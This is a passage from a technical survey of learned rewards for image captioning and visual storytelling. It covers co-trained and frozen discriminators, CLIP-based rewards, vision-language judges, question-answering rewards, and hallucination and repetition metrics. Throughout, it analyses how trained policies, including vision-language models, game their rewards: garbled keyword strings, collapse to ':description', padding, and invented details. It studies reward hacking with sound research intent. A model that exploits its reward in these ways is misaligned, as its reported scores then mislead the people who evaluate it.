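But the table does not prove gaming, because the policy was trained on scores from the co-trained evaluator, not the frozen one. The frozen evaluator had learned to recognise the stock phrases of a cross-entropy model. Captions without those phrases could score well because they were unfamiliar, even if the policy had never exploited the weakness. Demonstrating gaming would require training a policy on the frozen evaluator and showing that its score rose while an independent measure of quality fell. The table also includes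 no repeated runs, and the user study does not give separate results for Flickr30k.

The ideal score under Dai and colleagues' objective shows how co-training can correct such a weakness. If the objective omits mismatched captions and gives generated ones a weight of ½, the ideal score is $p_h/(p_h + \tfrac12 p_g)$, where $p_h$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities that a person and the policy write the sentence. Suppose people write a certain sentence with probability 0.001 and the cross-entropy model writes it with probability 0.0001, so its ideal score is 0.95. If adversarial training then raises the policy's probability to 0.05, a score frozen before that training stays at 0.95, but a co-trained score soon falls to 0.04, so the policy can get a higher reward by writing something else.

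The same example shows why a co-trained score is a poor measure of quality. The sentence describes the photograph as well as it did before, and its score fell only because the policy used it too often.

Dognin and colleagues tracked the scores of a fixed set of human captions through 40 epochs of adversarial training. In the first epoch, most scores were close to 0 or 1, but they soon moved away from these extremes. Because the captions and photographs stayed the same, a score of 0.7 can mean different things at different stages of training.

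Dai and colleagues argue that adversarial training made their evaluator better at telling human captions from machine ones, because the gap between their scores widened. On MSCOCO, the gap between human captions and those from a model trained with cross-entropy grew from 0.063 to 0.199. On Flickr30k it grew only from 0.017 to 0.025, so most of the evidence comes from MSCOCO.

### Judging a generator by its own evaluator

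Dai and colleagues also used the co-trained evaluator to test whether captions identify the images they describe. They used each caption generated for 5,000 MSCOCO images as a search query and ranked all 5,000 images by how well they matched it. They did this once with the evaluator and once with the generators' likelihoods, meaning the probability of the caption given each image.

| Ranking method | Captions from | Right image first | Right image in top ten |
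|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained evaluator | Cross-entropy | 5.06% | 29.30% |
| Co-trained evaluator | Adversarial | 14.30% | 55.82% |
| Generators' likelihoods | Cross-entropy | 9.88% | 39.94% |
| Generators' likelihoods | Adversarial | 12.04% | 41.78% |

Retrieval using the evaluator identified the right image nearly three times as often from the adversarial captions as from the cross-entropy captions, an advantage of 9.2 percentage points. The advantage fell to 2.2 points when retrieval used the likelihoods instead. Most of the apparent improvement therefore depended on scoring with the evaluator.

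This bias arises both because the policy was trained to raise the evaluator's score and because Dai and colleagues used the same evaluator in beam search to pick the test captions. The likelihood ranking is also biased, because each generator helps to score its own captions. The remaining gap of 2.2 points is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a search model unrelated to either generator would have been a better test.

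Dai and colleagues also compared the evaluator's scores with people's choices using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way and −1 if they order every pair the opposite way. The co-trained evaluator's correlation was 0.14, compared with −0.25 for SPICE and −0.30 for CIDEr. If there were no ties, the evaluator ordered about 57% of pairs the same way people did, and CIDEr 35%.

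The evaluator did better than the metrics here, but only slightly better than chance. The choice of captions also put CIDEr at a disadvantage, because it scores cross-entropy captions highest and people liked those least. CIDEr did correlate positively with human opinion in Anderson and colleagues' comparison of competition systems.

Scores for individual captions can be odd. One person described a photograph as "a woman holding a skateboard on a street", and another described it as "three women one with a skateboard outside a store". The evaluator gave the first caption 0.05 and the second 0.37. The second is more complete, but 0.05 is a very low score for a human caption of that image.

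Dognin and colleagues objected to using a discriminator to compare systems, because a GAN's generator is trained to maximise the discriminator's score. They instead used the semantic score, which comes from a separate model. They write that it correlates well with human ratings, and their appendix gives both scores for seven ensembles. The correlation across those seven is about 0.47, which could easily be due to chance with so few systems.

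Dognin and colleagues also tried to fool the semantic score by hand. The caption "ball ball ball ball" scored about zero for a tennis photograph, so simple repetition did not work. They acknowledge that other tricks might work. A few handwritten attacks are a much weaker test than training a policy on the score, since a policy can generate millions of captions during training.

### The evidence for AREL's reward

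In Wang and colleagues' plot of the learned rewards, human stories score higher on average than AREL's. They conclude from this that the reward is closer to human perception than the metrics are.

The difference in reward between human stories and the policy's stories in the plot shows only that training worked, because the reward network was trained to score human stories higher. A test of whether the reward measures story quality would compare it with human ratings of individual stories. Wang and colleagues had such ratings from their Turing test and compared them with BLEU and CIDEr, but they do not report the same comparison for the learned reward.

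Another useful test would be to use AREL's reward network to score the nonsense from the METEOR-trained model. The network trained on human stories and on fairly readable stories from the policy, so it may not have learned to give a low score to a sentence like "They were to be in the". This matters less during AREL training, because the policy rarely writes such sentences, and if it started to, the reward network would train on them too. It would matter a great deal if someone froze the reward network and used it to train a new policy.

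Human judges preferred AREL's stories to those of the cross-entropy model, so the policy did not game its reward as crudely as it gamed METEOR. It could still game the reward more subtly, because the reward scores each sentence separately and a policy can earn a high score five times with nearly the same sentence. AREL's stories are repetitive, but Hsu and colleagues did not measure repetition in the cross-entropy model's stories, so the learned reward may not be the cause.

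Wang and colleagues bounded the reward because training was very unstable with unbounded functions such as ReLU. The bound stabilizes training, but it does not make the reward rank stories more accurately.

### Attacks on a learned caption critic

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning*, attacked a discriminator they had built to replace metrics such as CIDEr. The discriminator, which they called a critique, receives a photograph, a human reference caption and a candidate caption, and estimates the probability that a person wrote the candidate. In the first version, all the machine captions in its training data came from three public captioning systems.

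Cui and colleagues then altered human captions by swapping in a human caption from another image, shuffling the words, or replacing words with random ones from the vocabulary. The critic gave high scores to all three kinds.

The random words fooled the critic because captioning systems of the time used few rare words, so it could identify human captions largely by the presence of such words. A random string such as "giraffe quilt harbour trombone" contains even more of them. The adversarial captioners had larger vocabularies than likelihood-trained ones, and a discriminator with this weakness would reward rare words whether or not they fit the image.

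Cui and colleagues added altered captions to the critic's training data as negative examples. They also added captions sampled at random from a captioner, which use a wider range of words than its usual output. The critic became much better at rejecting shuffled and random words, and reasonably good at rejecting captions from similar images.

The first critic was better at separating human from machine captions, but it did so by learning an easier task that hardly involved the photograph. A discriminator's accuracy at separating the two is therefore a poor guide to whether it will make a good reward. Shetty and colleagues used accuracy to decide when their discriminator needed more training, although theirs also had to reject mismatched captions.

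Even with the extra examples, a critic that placed the image and caption features side by side and took a weighted sum still gave high scores to captions from other images. Critics that had an extra layer or multiplied the features together did not. The published formula for AREL's reward network also adds the image and sentence features, so Cui and colleagues' result supports the suspicion that AREL's reward could not measure whether a sentence fits its photograph.

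They then measured how well the critic's scores matched human opinion of 12 systems from the 2015 MSCOCO competition.

| Measure | Correlation with share of captions judged as good as human | Correlation with share passing a Turing test |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| CIDEr | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| METEOR | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| SPICE | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Critic without altered captions | 0.82 | 0.81 |
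| Critic with altered captions | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Training the critic on the altered captions improved both its agreement with human opinion and its resistance to attack. But the comparison covered only 12 systems, and the human ratings were for different images from the ones the critic scored. Cui and colleagues also trained a new critic for each system on half of its captions, then used it to score the other half. Each critic had therefore recently been trained on output from the system it scored, which makes it closer to a co-trained discriminator than to a frozen one.

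A reward has to compare individual captions, and the critic was only slightly better at this than older metrics. Its Kendall correlation with expert ratings of individual captions was 0.466, compared with 0.456 for SPICE and 0.736 between human raters. Models trained with SPICE as the reward had already produced long, repetitive captions, so the critic's similar correlation gives little reason to expect it to do better. Cui and colleagues say gaming is "definitely a concern" for their metric and others, and leave training a caption generator against the critic to future work.

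### CLIP as a frozen reward

CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and texts from the web. One network turns images into vectors and the other turns texts into vectors, so that the vectors for an image and its own text point in similar directions. Because CLIP can compare a caption directly with an image, it can serve as a reward without human reference captions.

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, hoped that this would produce more specific captions. MSCOCO references often mention only the main objects, and a policy that trains to match them learns to leave out the details that distinguish one image from another. For image vector $f(I)$ and caption vector $g(c)$, their reward was

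$$\text{CLIP-S}(I,c) = 2.5 \times \max\big(\cos(f(I), g(c)),\,0\big).$$

They trained a captioner on likelihood for 15 epochs, then used a version of SCST for 25 more with different rewards. CLIP stayed fixed while the captioner trained. The last column shows how often a search with the caption ranked the right photograph first.

| Reward | CIDEr | METEOR | CLIP-S | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
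| None (likelihood only) | 110.3 | 27.2 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 28.7 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIP-S | 11.2 | 18.7 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr and CLIP-S | 124.6 | 28.8 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| CLIP-S and grammar | 71.0 | 24.9 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

Training with CLIP-S as the only reward raised the reward but made the text worse. One caption for an airport photograph starts sensibly with rows of parked planes but ends "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP was trained to match images with text, not to judge grammar, so words such as "terminal" and "window" can raise the similarity even when they are repeated or don't belong in the sentence.

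The CLIP-trained captions are better than their CIDEr score of 11.2 suggests, because some contain correct details missing from the references. Cho and colleagues checked this against more detailed human descriptions of 1,000 images. The CLIP-trained captions included 20.8% of the words people used for the background, compared with 13.1% for the CIDEr-trained captions. CLIP therefore gave useful information about the image while also rewarding garbled language.

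The search results are less convincing because the search engine was also a CLIP model. Captions from the model trained on CLIP-S found the right photograph 42.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for human captions. As in Dai and colleagues' retrieval test, the evaluation model was closely related to the reward, so the result does not show that the garbled captions would help a person find the photograph.

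To fix the grammar, Cho and colleagues made bad captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human-written captions. They used these to fine-tune CLIP's text network and to train a small extra network that estimates the probability $g$ that a caption is grammatical. The new reward, $2 \times \text{CLIP-S} + g$, removed the repetition and raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0. For the airport image, the new captioner wrote "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". The planes are not on the terminal, but the sentence is readable and mentions the wet ground, which the CIDEr-trained model's caption does not.

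Cui and colleagues used nearly the same remedy for their critic. In both cases, researchers identified a fault, generated examples of it and trained the network to reject them. Faults that nobody included can remain, and a frozen reward does not update to penalize them while the policy trains.

Ten people compared captions for 50 images. They preferred the repaired system's captions to the CIDEr-trained captions by 51.0% to 30.8%, and to the likelihood-trained captions by 49.0% to 41.8%. Cho and colleagues call both preferences strong. With about 500 answers per comparison, the first lead is about five standard errors, but the second is only 1.7, even assuming that every answer is independent. The judges did not rate captions from the unrepaired reward, so these results cannot show how much the repair improved the captions according to human judges.

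Later work continued to adjust CLIP. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) fine-tunes CLIP on MSCOCO captions and compares it as a reward with two existing CLIP-based scores and CIDEr.

### Vision-language models as judges

By 2025, researchers could ask a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, to grade a caption directly. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested two such judges. They trained a policy, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has about three billion parameters. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several captions for an image and makes those with above-average rewards more probable.

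The two judges failed in opposite ways. With UnifiedReward, a model built to grade images and text, the captions kept getting shorter until the policy wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues think this happened because UnifiedReward was trained on many short captions from text-to-image datasets. With an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the policy wrote long passages that had little to do with the image.

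They measured the damage by giving each caption to a text-only language model and asking it questions about the image.

| Captioner | Average score over 11 question sets |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no further training | 39.9 |
| Trained with UnifiedReward as judge | 38.4 |
| Trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 |
| CapRL | 48.3 |

The UnifiedReward model scored only 1.5 points below the starting model. A model that wrote ":description" every time could not have scored that high, so the tested version probably dates from before the complete collapse. The long-winded model scored higher than the starting model despite its irrelevant passages, which suggests that the test does not penalise padding much as long as the caption contains the useful facts.

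Xing and colleagues conclude that rewards from such judges are fundamentally unreliable, but results from two small judges are not enough to support that. Stronger models or more specific grading instructions might avoid this failure. The experiment does show that a judge can interpret images and language far better than a discriminator from 2017 and still favor longer text, which a policy can exploit.

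### Rewards based on answering questions

CapRL replaces the judge's opinion with a test of usefulness. A text-only language model receives the caption and tries to answer multiple-choice questions about the image. If the question is "What color is the frisbee?", a caption that mentions a red frisbee lets the model choose the right answer. The reward is the share of correct answers,

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer}(c, q_k) = \text{correct answer}\big],$$

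over $N$ questions drawn at random from those available for the image. The system shuffles the answer options each time, because language models can favour certain positions.

The questions must also be hard to guess. A larger model wrote them, and Xing and colleagues kept only those that a vision-language model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. Without this filter, the policy could earn a reward for questions that can be answered from general knowledge.

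This reward is harder to game with empty praise or fluent filler, but it checks only the facts that the questions cover. Suppose three questions about a photograph cover the colour of the frisbee, the kind of animal and the surface it is standing on. The caption "A dog on grass jumps for a red frisbee" earns full marks. It still earns full marks if "while two children watch from a blue car" is added, even if there are no children and no car. Extra details can also raise the expected reward, because some of them may happen to answer another question. Training therefore encourages longer captions without directly discouraging doubtful details.

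Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, tracked the reward, length and correctness of captions during training with a question-answering reward. Late in training, the reward kept rising while correctness fell markedly. A model judged correctness, so the size of the fall depends on how reliable that model's judgments were. Even so, these measurements follow one policy while its own reward rises and a separate measure gets worse, which is evidence that Dai and colleagues' table lacks.

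Their solution was to add a second reward. A model breaks the caption into small statements, and a frozen judge estimates how well the image supports each one. The total reward is

$$R = \alpha\,R_{\text{complete}} + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{correct}},$$

where the first part is the share of questions the caption answers and the second is the average support for its statements. If the frisbee caption makes four true statements and the addition makes two false ones, correctness falls from 1 to about 0.67. The invented children and car now lower the reward.

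#### Better answers, worse captions?

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) found another drawback of question-answering rewards. They tested the published CapRL model and the model it was trained from on three benchmarks. DCScore checks a caption's statements for correctness and completeness. CaptionQA measures how well a caption helps a model answer questions. CapArena compares a system's captions directly with those of other systems, and the score is positive if the system wins more often than it loses.

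| Captioner | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

CapRL gained 12.6 points on CaptionQA, which closely resembles its reward, but lost 16.6 on CapArena. Its captions became three times as long. On CaptionQA it beat GPT-4o, an older but much larger OpenAI model that scored 78.7 there and 10.3 on CapArena. Training on METEOR similarly raised a score close to the reward and lowered another, but it did much more damage. CapRL's DCScore improved, so its longer captions did contain more correct information.

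Tang and colleagues got the opposite result for CapRL on CapArena. Using Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger vision-language model, as the judge, they found that CapRL scored 17.6 and the starting model −6.9, an improvement of more than 24 points. The starting model's score also differs greatly between the two papers, so the test conditions cannot have been the same. The results may differ because one judge rewarded the length of CapRL's captions and the other penalised it. Without human ratings of the same captions, it is hard to tell which result better matches readers' preferences.

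CapRL's main test has a similar problem to Dai and colleagues' retrieval test. Like the reward, it measures how well a language model answers questions from the caption, and both use versions of Qwen2.5-3B. The test's questions come from independent benchmarks, though, which makes it somewhat more demanding.

In a second test, further removed from the reward, Xing and colleagues used CapRL's captions to train other vision-language models and compared them with models trained on existing caption collections. With the same images, CapRL's captions raised the average benchmark score from 56.7 to 58.7 for one collection and from 57.1 to 59.9 for another. So the captions were useful as training data, though people might find them too long to read.

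#### Limits on length

In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) extend CapRL to video and add a reward for staying within a length limit. Without it, they say, a policy could write redundant text to cover more of the answers. The length reward is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), then falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. These limits are far above the average length that Ye and colleagues measured for CapRL, so they prevent extreme cases but would hardly affect an ordinary CapRL caption.

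On a separate caption benchmark, CapRL++ training raised coverage of the image from 59.3 to 73.7 and factuality from 79.3 to 80.5. Accuracy did not fall in this test, whereas it did fall in Tang and colleagues' training curves. But factuality is the share of statements that are true, so a longer caption can have the same score and many more errors. For example, a caption with 20 statements that is 79.3% correct has about four errors, while one with 60 statements that is 80.5% correct has about 12.

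Ye and colleagues chose a stricter length limit for BalCapRL. Their policy gets no reward for clear and fluent language if its caption is much longer or much shorter than a reference caption. The other two rewards measure the share of the caption's statements that are correct and how much of the reference the caption covers. They need both limits because a policy can raise the first of these rewards by writing very little and the second by writing a lot.

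They also count a statement as correct only if a person could point to what it describes, which rules out "the scene conveys a sense of joy" but not "the dog has a red collar." Without this rule, a policy could fill its captions with vague remarks that no judge would mark as false.

How the rewards are combined also matters. Ordinary GRPO adds them up before comparing captions, so a caption with 0.9 for correctness and 0.3 for coverage gets the same total as one with 0.6 for both. BalCapRL compares the captions on each reward separately and then combines the results. A low score on one reward can then count differently from a low score on another, depending on how much the sampled captions vary on each.

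BalCapRL improved on its starting model on all three benchmarks, although CapRL scored higher on CaptionQA. BalCapRL's rewards come from language models and vision-language models, so these results are evidence against the view that model judges are generally unreliable. The 30-point gain on CapArena is more informative than the gain on DCScore, because DCScore is similar to BalCapRL's own reward.

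### Checking individual claims

Two other systems from May 2026 give the judge a narrower task than grading a whole caption. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), the judge lists the differences between the policy's caption and a reference caption, then checks each one against the image. The policy loses reward for specific errors, but not for disagreeing with the reference when the reference is wrong. A general preference for long or short captions should affect this reward less, although the judge can still misread the image.

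*VCap* (2026) also gives a frozen judge the image and both captions. The judge lists problems and grades correctness, completeness and text quality from 0 to 10. As training continues, the policy writes better reference captions, which become part of the reward and change the standard for a good caption. As in co-training, the policy's progress affects its later rewards. The judge's weaknesses remain, however, because it never trains on the captions that exploit them.

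Co-trained discriminators are still used for text without images, as in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*. To test whether updating the discriminator prevents gaming, researchers would need to train the same model twice from the same starting point, once with the discriminator frozen and once with it co-trained, and have people or an unrelated model judge the results. Dai and colleagues' two evaluators do not provide that comparison, because both scored captions from a single policy, which was trained with the co-trained evaluator.

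## Errors in the generated captions and stories

Overall scores and human preferences do not show which mistakes a system makes. Several groups have counted specific mistakes in captions and stories. Some of these mistakes became rarer after adversarial training, while others remained common.

### Objects that are not in the photograph

Object hallucination means naming an object that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image of a woman talking on a cell phone. One system's caption added that she was sitting on a bench, although there was no bench. That caption had a CIDEr score of 87, compared with 54 for a shorter, correct caption from another system.

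To count such errors, they introduced a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has a version for sentences and one for objects:

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions that name an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects named}}{\text{all objects named}}.$$

The caption with the bench names three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), so one third of its objects are hallucinated. A list of synonyms maps words to object types, so that "player" counts as a person, and a separate rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if MSCOCO's annotators outlined it in the image or if any of the human captions mentions it. Both sources are needed because people leave out many objects when they describe a scene, and say "table" for furniture that the annotators did not label as a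 dining table.

Rohrbach and colleagues applied CHAIR to captions for the usual MSCOCO test images. The table gives the percentages before and after further training with either CIDEr or a discriminator as the reward. The last row shows Shetty and colleagues' captioner, which starts from their own cross-entropy model.

| Captioner | Further training | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among all objects named |
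|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | CIDEr | 17.7 → 17.7 | 12.6 → 12.9 |
| FC | CIDEr | 15.4 → 14.4 | 11.0 → 10.1 |
| Att2In | CIDEr | 10.8 → 12.2 | 7.9 → 8.4 |
| TopDown | CIDEr | 8.4 → 13.6 | 6.1 → 8.8 |
| TopDown with object boxes | CIDEr | 8.3 → 10.4 | 5.9 → 6.9 |
| Shetty and colleagues | Discriminator | 10.7 → 8.2 | 7.7 → 6.5 |

Adversarial training reduced hallucination from 10.7% to 8.2%, even though it lowered CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3. With 5,000 test images, the drop in hallucination is about four standard errors, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain it. But it comes from a single pair of trained models, and another training run could give a different result.

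Part of the drop in the sentence-level rate probably comes from captions naming fewer objects, which gives them fewer chances to be wrong. If no caption names more than one absent object, dividing the sentence-level rate by the object-level rate gives the average number of objects per caption, which fell from 1.39 before adversarial training to 1.26 after it. The object-level rate, which accounts for the number of objects named, fell by 16%, compared with 23% for the sentence-level rate.

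Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that people rarely name absent objects, so a discriminator can use the mention of one as strong evidence that a machine wrote the caption. This is plausible, especially since Shetty and colleagues also trained their discriminator to reject captions written for other images. However, their policy had an unusual advantage because its input included the output of an object detector for the same 80 object types that CHAIR counts. The cross-entropy model had this input too, so the comparison is fair, but a captioner without a detector might not improve as much.

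CIDEr training increased hallucination in all three models with attention, most of all in TopDown, but not in the two simpler models. CIDEr may penalise the mention of an absent object too lightly, as in the bench example, where the extra words could still match the references. The decoding method also affects hallucination. All the figures in the table come from beam search, but with greedy decoding the CIDEr-trained Att2In model's rate fell from 12.2% to 10.8%, the same as the cross-entropy model's rate with beam search.

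Models trained without a discriminator can also reach a low rate. TopDown reached 8.4% with cross-entropy training alone, and Neural Baby Talk, which builds its captions around detected objects, reached 7.4%.

Many hallucinations seem to come from familiar word combinations. The most frequently hallucinated object was a dining table, often after "sitting" or "on top of", and "kitchen" often came before an absent sink. In the adversarial captions, the most frequently hallucinated object was a person. The researchers found that models with high hallucination rates tended to make mistakes that a language model would also make without access to the image, while models with low rates tended to make mistakes that an image classifier would make. They did not find that a larger vocabulary went with more hallucination, so the larger vocabulary of adversarial captions does not by itself imply more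 invented objects.

The evidence on learned rewards is still narrow, covering one adversarial captioner and 80 types of object, which do not include hats or trees. CHAIR captures only part of what people care about. Three workers rated each caption that five systems produced for 500 images, and the average correlation between CIDEr and their ratings was 0.28. Combining CIDEr with a score for the absence of hallucination raised the correlation to 0.32.

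### Wrong colours and counts

When Dai and colleagues examined their adversarial captioner's failures, they found that a major kind of error was a wrong detail, such as the colour of a hat or the number of people. They do not report how often these errors occurred or whether the cross-entropy model made fewer of them. They suggest that the training data has too few examples of each detail for the policy to learn it reliably, and that training for variety and overall quality may encourage the policy to include details that it gets wrong.

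Shetty and colleagues report SPICE scores by type of claim, though for a different captioner. These scores are also multiplied by 100.

| Type of claim | Cross-entropy, beam search | Adversarial, beam search | Cross-entropy, sampling | Adversarial, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 34.5 | 31.8 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| Relations | 4.9 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Colour | 10.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Count | 2.5 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
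| Size | 3.4 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 5.3 |

With adversarial training, the captioner's scores for counts and sizes rose, though the score for counts was still low. Its scores for objects and relations fell. The colour score fell with beam search but rose with sampling, so it is not clear that the training made the captioner worse at colours.

A captioner's SPICE score for counts can rise even when it gets more counts wrong. SPICE combines precision and recall, and a captioner that almost never mentions a number has very low recall. Suppose 100 photographs have human captions that include a number. If a captioner includes a number for five of them and gets four right, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.04, for a combined score of 0.08. If it includes a number for 40 and gets 20 right, its precision falls to 0.5, but its recall rises to 0.2 and its combined score to 0.29. The score more than triples,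 while wrong counts increase from one to 20.

A captioner can invent fewer objects and still get more details wrong, because CHAIR counts only mentions of objects that are absent from the image. If a caption mentions "three dogs" when there are four, or gives a dog the wrong colour, CHAIR counts no error. A captioner can also name fewer absent objects and still get a lower SPICE score for objects, because SPICE also penalises it for leaving out objects mentioned in the human-written captions.

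The discriminator's training examples may encourage this pattern. Captions borrowed from other photographs usually describe quite different scenes, so the discriminator learns to reject a caption that mentions a surfboard when the photograph shows a kitchen. Borrowed captions are rarely wrong only about a detail such as the colour of a hat, so it has little opportunity to learn to reject such errors, and a specific colour may make a caption look more human. Testing this explanation would require human captions with a single altered detail, and neither Dai's group nor Shetty's reports such a test.

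### Repeated sentences and picture descriptions

Stories can also contain errors that a single caption cannot. For *The Steep Road to Happily Ever After* (2019), Yatri Modi and Natalie Parde trained AREL with its public code, read the stories it produced and sorted the errors into categories. One story included "the streets were empty" and then "the streets were full of people". In another, the narrator changed from a graduate who was "so excited" to someone describing how proud "he" was. A third contained the line "as the sun went down, the sun went down".

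The two most common faults were repeated sentences and what Modi and Parde call descriptions in isolation, such as "this is a picture of a woman", which belong in a caption rather than a story.

| | AREL | Contextualize, Show and Tell | GLAC Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1,010 | 1,938 | 1,010 |
| Repeated sentences | 19.7% | 15.4% | 2.1% |
| Descriptions in isolation | 29.0% | 15.8% | 0% |

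METEOR scores did not reliably reflect these faults. An AREL story about a wedding repeated "the flowers were so beautiful" and included a picture description, yet it scored 34.0, while a reasonable AREL story about a Halloween party scored 24.4.

Modi and Parde blame AREL's repetition on its parallel decoders. The comparison with Contextualize, Show and Tell supports this. That system has no learned reward, but its decoders also generate each sentence without access to the previous one, and its stories repeat themselves almost as often.

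GLAC Net's low rates are weaker evidence because it not only passes information from one sentence to the next but also suppresses repetition directly. It samples each word a hundred times, picks the most frequent result and lowers the probability of words that the story has already used. As a side effect, many GLAC Net stories repeat one sentence pattern, as in "the bridge is amazing. the water is so nice."

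Parallel decoding causes repetition because each sentence is generated independently of the others. If each of the five sentences has a 17% chance of being "we had a great time", about 20% of stories will contain that sentence at least twice, which is close to AREL's actual rate. Photographs in one album often look alike, which makes repetition even more likely.

AREL rewards each sentence separately, so it could reduce repetition within a story only indirectly. If the policy overuses a stock sentence, the co-trained reward network can learn to give that sentence a lower reward. Reducing the sentence's probability from 17% to 10% would cut the share of stories that repeat it from 20% to 8%.

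Nobody has counted these errors in stories from the cross-entropy model, which has the same network as AREL but no learned reward, so the reward's effect on their number is unknown. The human comparison by Wang and colleagues is weak evidence that the reward did not make them more common. Workers clearly preferred AREL's stories on expressiveness, a criterion that included a lack of repetition, but they chose the better story as a whole on that criterion and did not mark individual repetitions.

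Picture descriptions had already appeared in Huang and colleagues' likelihood-trained stories, and Modi and Parde found them in stories from the BLEU-trained version of Wang and colleagues' model. Modi and Parde suspect that such sentences are a safe choice when a model's predictions are uncertain. Still, AREL produced them at almost twice the rate of Contextualize, Show and Tell, a difference of about eight standard errors. The learned reward might explain some of this gap, but so might the different networks, image features and search settings.

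### More men than in the training stories

Wang and colleagues noticed that their generated stories also exaggerated a gender imbalance in the data. Men appeared 2.06 times as often as women in the training stories, 2.16 times as often in the human test stories, and 3.44 times as often in the generated stories. The models also exaggerated the share of parties among common events.

Searching for the most probable sentence can have this effect by itself, so the learned reward may not be responsible. If a photograph leaves a person's sex unclear, a model might give "he" a probability of two thirds and "she" one third. Random sampling would preserve that ratio over many stories, but a model that always picks the more likely word would write "he" every time. AREL uses beam search, which strongly favours likely words. Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to "the models" and give no separate ratio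 for cross-entropy training, so their figures show only that the learned reward did not prevent it.

### Measuring stories without reference texts

Researchers have since built automatic measures for some of these faults. In *RoViST*, Wang, Han and Poon (2022) proposed three scores that rate a story without comparing it with human-written references. The scores measure visual grounding (how well the story's nouns match the photographs), coherence, and the absence of repetition.

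RoViST measures coherence with a language model trained to distinguish two consecutive sentences in their original order from the same two sentences swapped. The score is the average probability that each sentence follows the one before it. For repetition, RoViST divides the number of different words that two sentences share by the number of different words in the two combined. "The bride and groom were very happy to be married" and the same sentence with "so" instead of "very" share nine of eleven words, an overlap of 0.82. The measure also compares four-word pieces within each sentence, averages the results and subtracts the average from 1.

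A related measure counts repeated runs of *n* words across the whole story. *Context-aware Visual Storytelling with Visual Prefix Tuning and Contrastive Learning* (2024), which includes AREL among its baselines, defines it as

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{different runs of } n \text{ words}}{\text{all runs of } n \text{ words}}.$$

Both measures handle paraphrases poorly. One AREL story mentions "many different kinds of fruits and vegetables" and, in the next sentence, "a variety of fruits and vegetables". If these two phrases were the whole text, only three of the eleven two-word sequences would be repeats, although the second phrase adds no information.

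The grounding score starts with ten regions from each photograph. For every noun $T_i$ in the story, it finds the most similar region $I_j$, and then computes

$$S = \log \sum_i \exp\big(w_i \max_j \cos(T_i, I_j)\big),$$

where the weight $w_i$ is higher for nouns that occur in few stories. Wang, Han and Poon warn that a story can score well by mentioning many things that are not visible. The formula shows why. A noun with a similarity of zero still adds $e^0 = 1$ to the sum, so ten irrelevant nouns give a score of $\ln 10 = 2.3$. A story whose only noun has a weight of 3 and a similarity of 0.6 scores just 1.8. The measure would therefore be a risky reward, because a policy could raise it by listing nouns.

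Despite this weakness, RoViST matched human opinion better than the older metrics. In a test with 26 people and 80 stories from four systems, including AREL, its total score had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the ratings, compared with 0.33 for METEOR and 0.05 for BLEU-4. The test somewhat favoured RoViST, since people rated the same three qualities that it measures. When they voted for the best story, coherence had the strongest correlation with the ranking, at 0.66, compared with 0.42 for grounding and 0.38 for non-repetition.

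*GROOViST* (2023) examined RoViST's grounding score and proposed a replacement. The new score uses CLIP to compare each noun phrase with parts of the photographs, then subtracts the average similarity in the dataset, so a phrase that matches nothing lowers the total instead of raising it. It gives concrete words such as "skateboard" more weight than abstract ones such as "time" and divides the total by the number of noun phrases.

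These scores leave open how much grounding or repetition a good story should have. Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle (2024), in *Not (yet) the whole story*, therefore scored a human story for the same photographs and measured the distance from it:

$$d = \frac{|C_H - C_M| + |G_H - G_M| + |R_H - R_M|}{3}.$$

$C$, $G$ and $R$ stand for coherence, grounding and non-repetition, and the subscripts stand for human and machine. The study compared AREL and GLAC Net with three newer systems. TAPM is a storytelling model built on a pretrained language model, while LLaVA and BLIP-2 are general vision-language models that were not trained on VIST. The table shows their scores for stories about one bonfire party, with the distances calculated from the formula.

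| Story | Coherence | Grounding | Non-repetition | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.993 | 0.933 | 0.968 | – |
| TAPM | 0.992 | 0.597 | 0.938 | 0.12 |
| LLaVA | 0.999 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.16 |
| GLAC Net | 0.974 | 0.336 | 0.960 | 0.21 |
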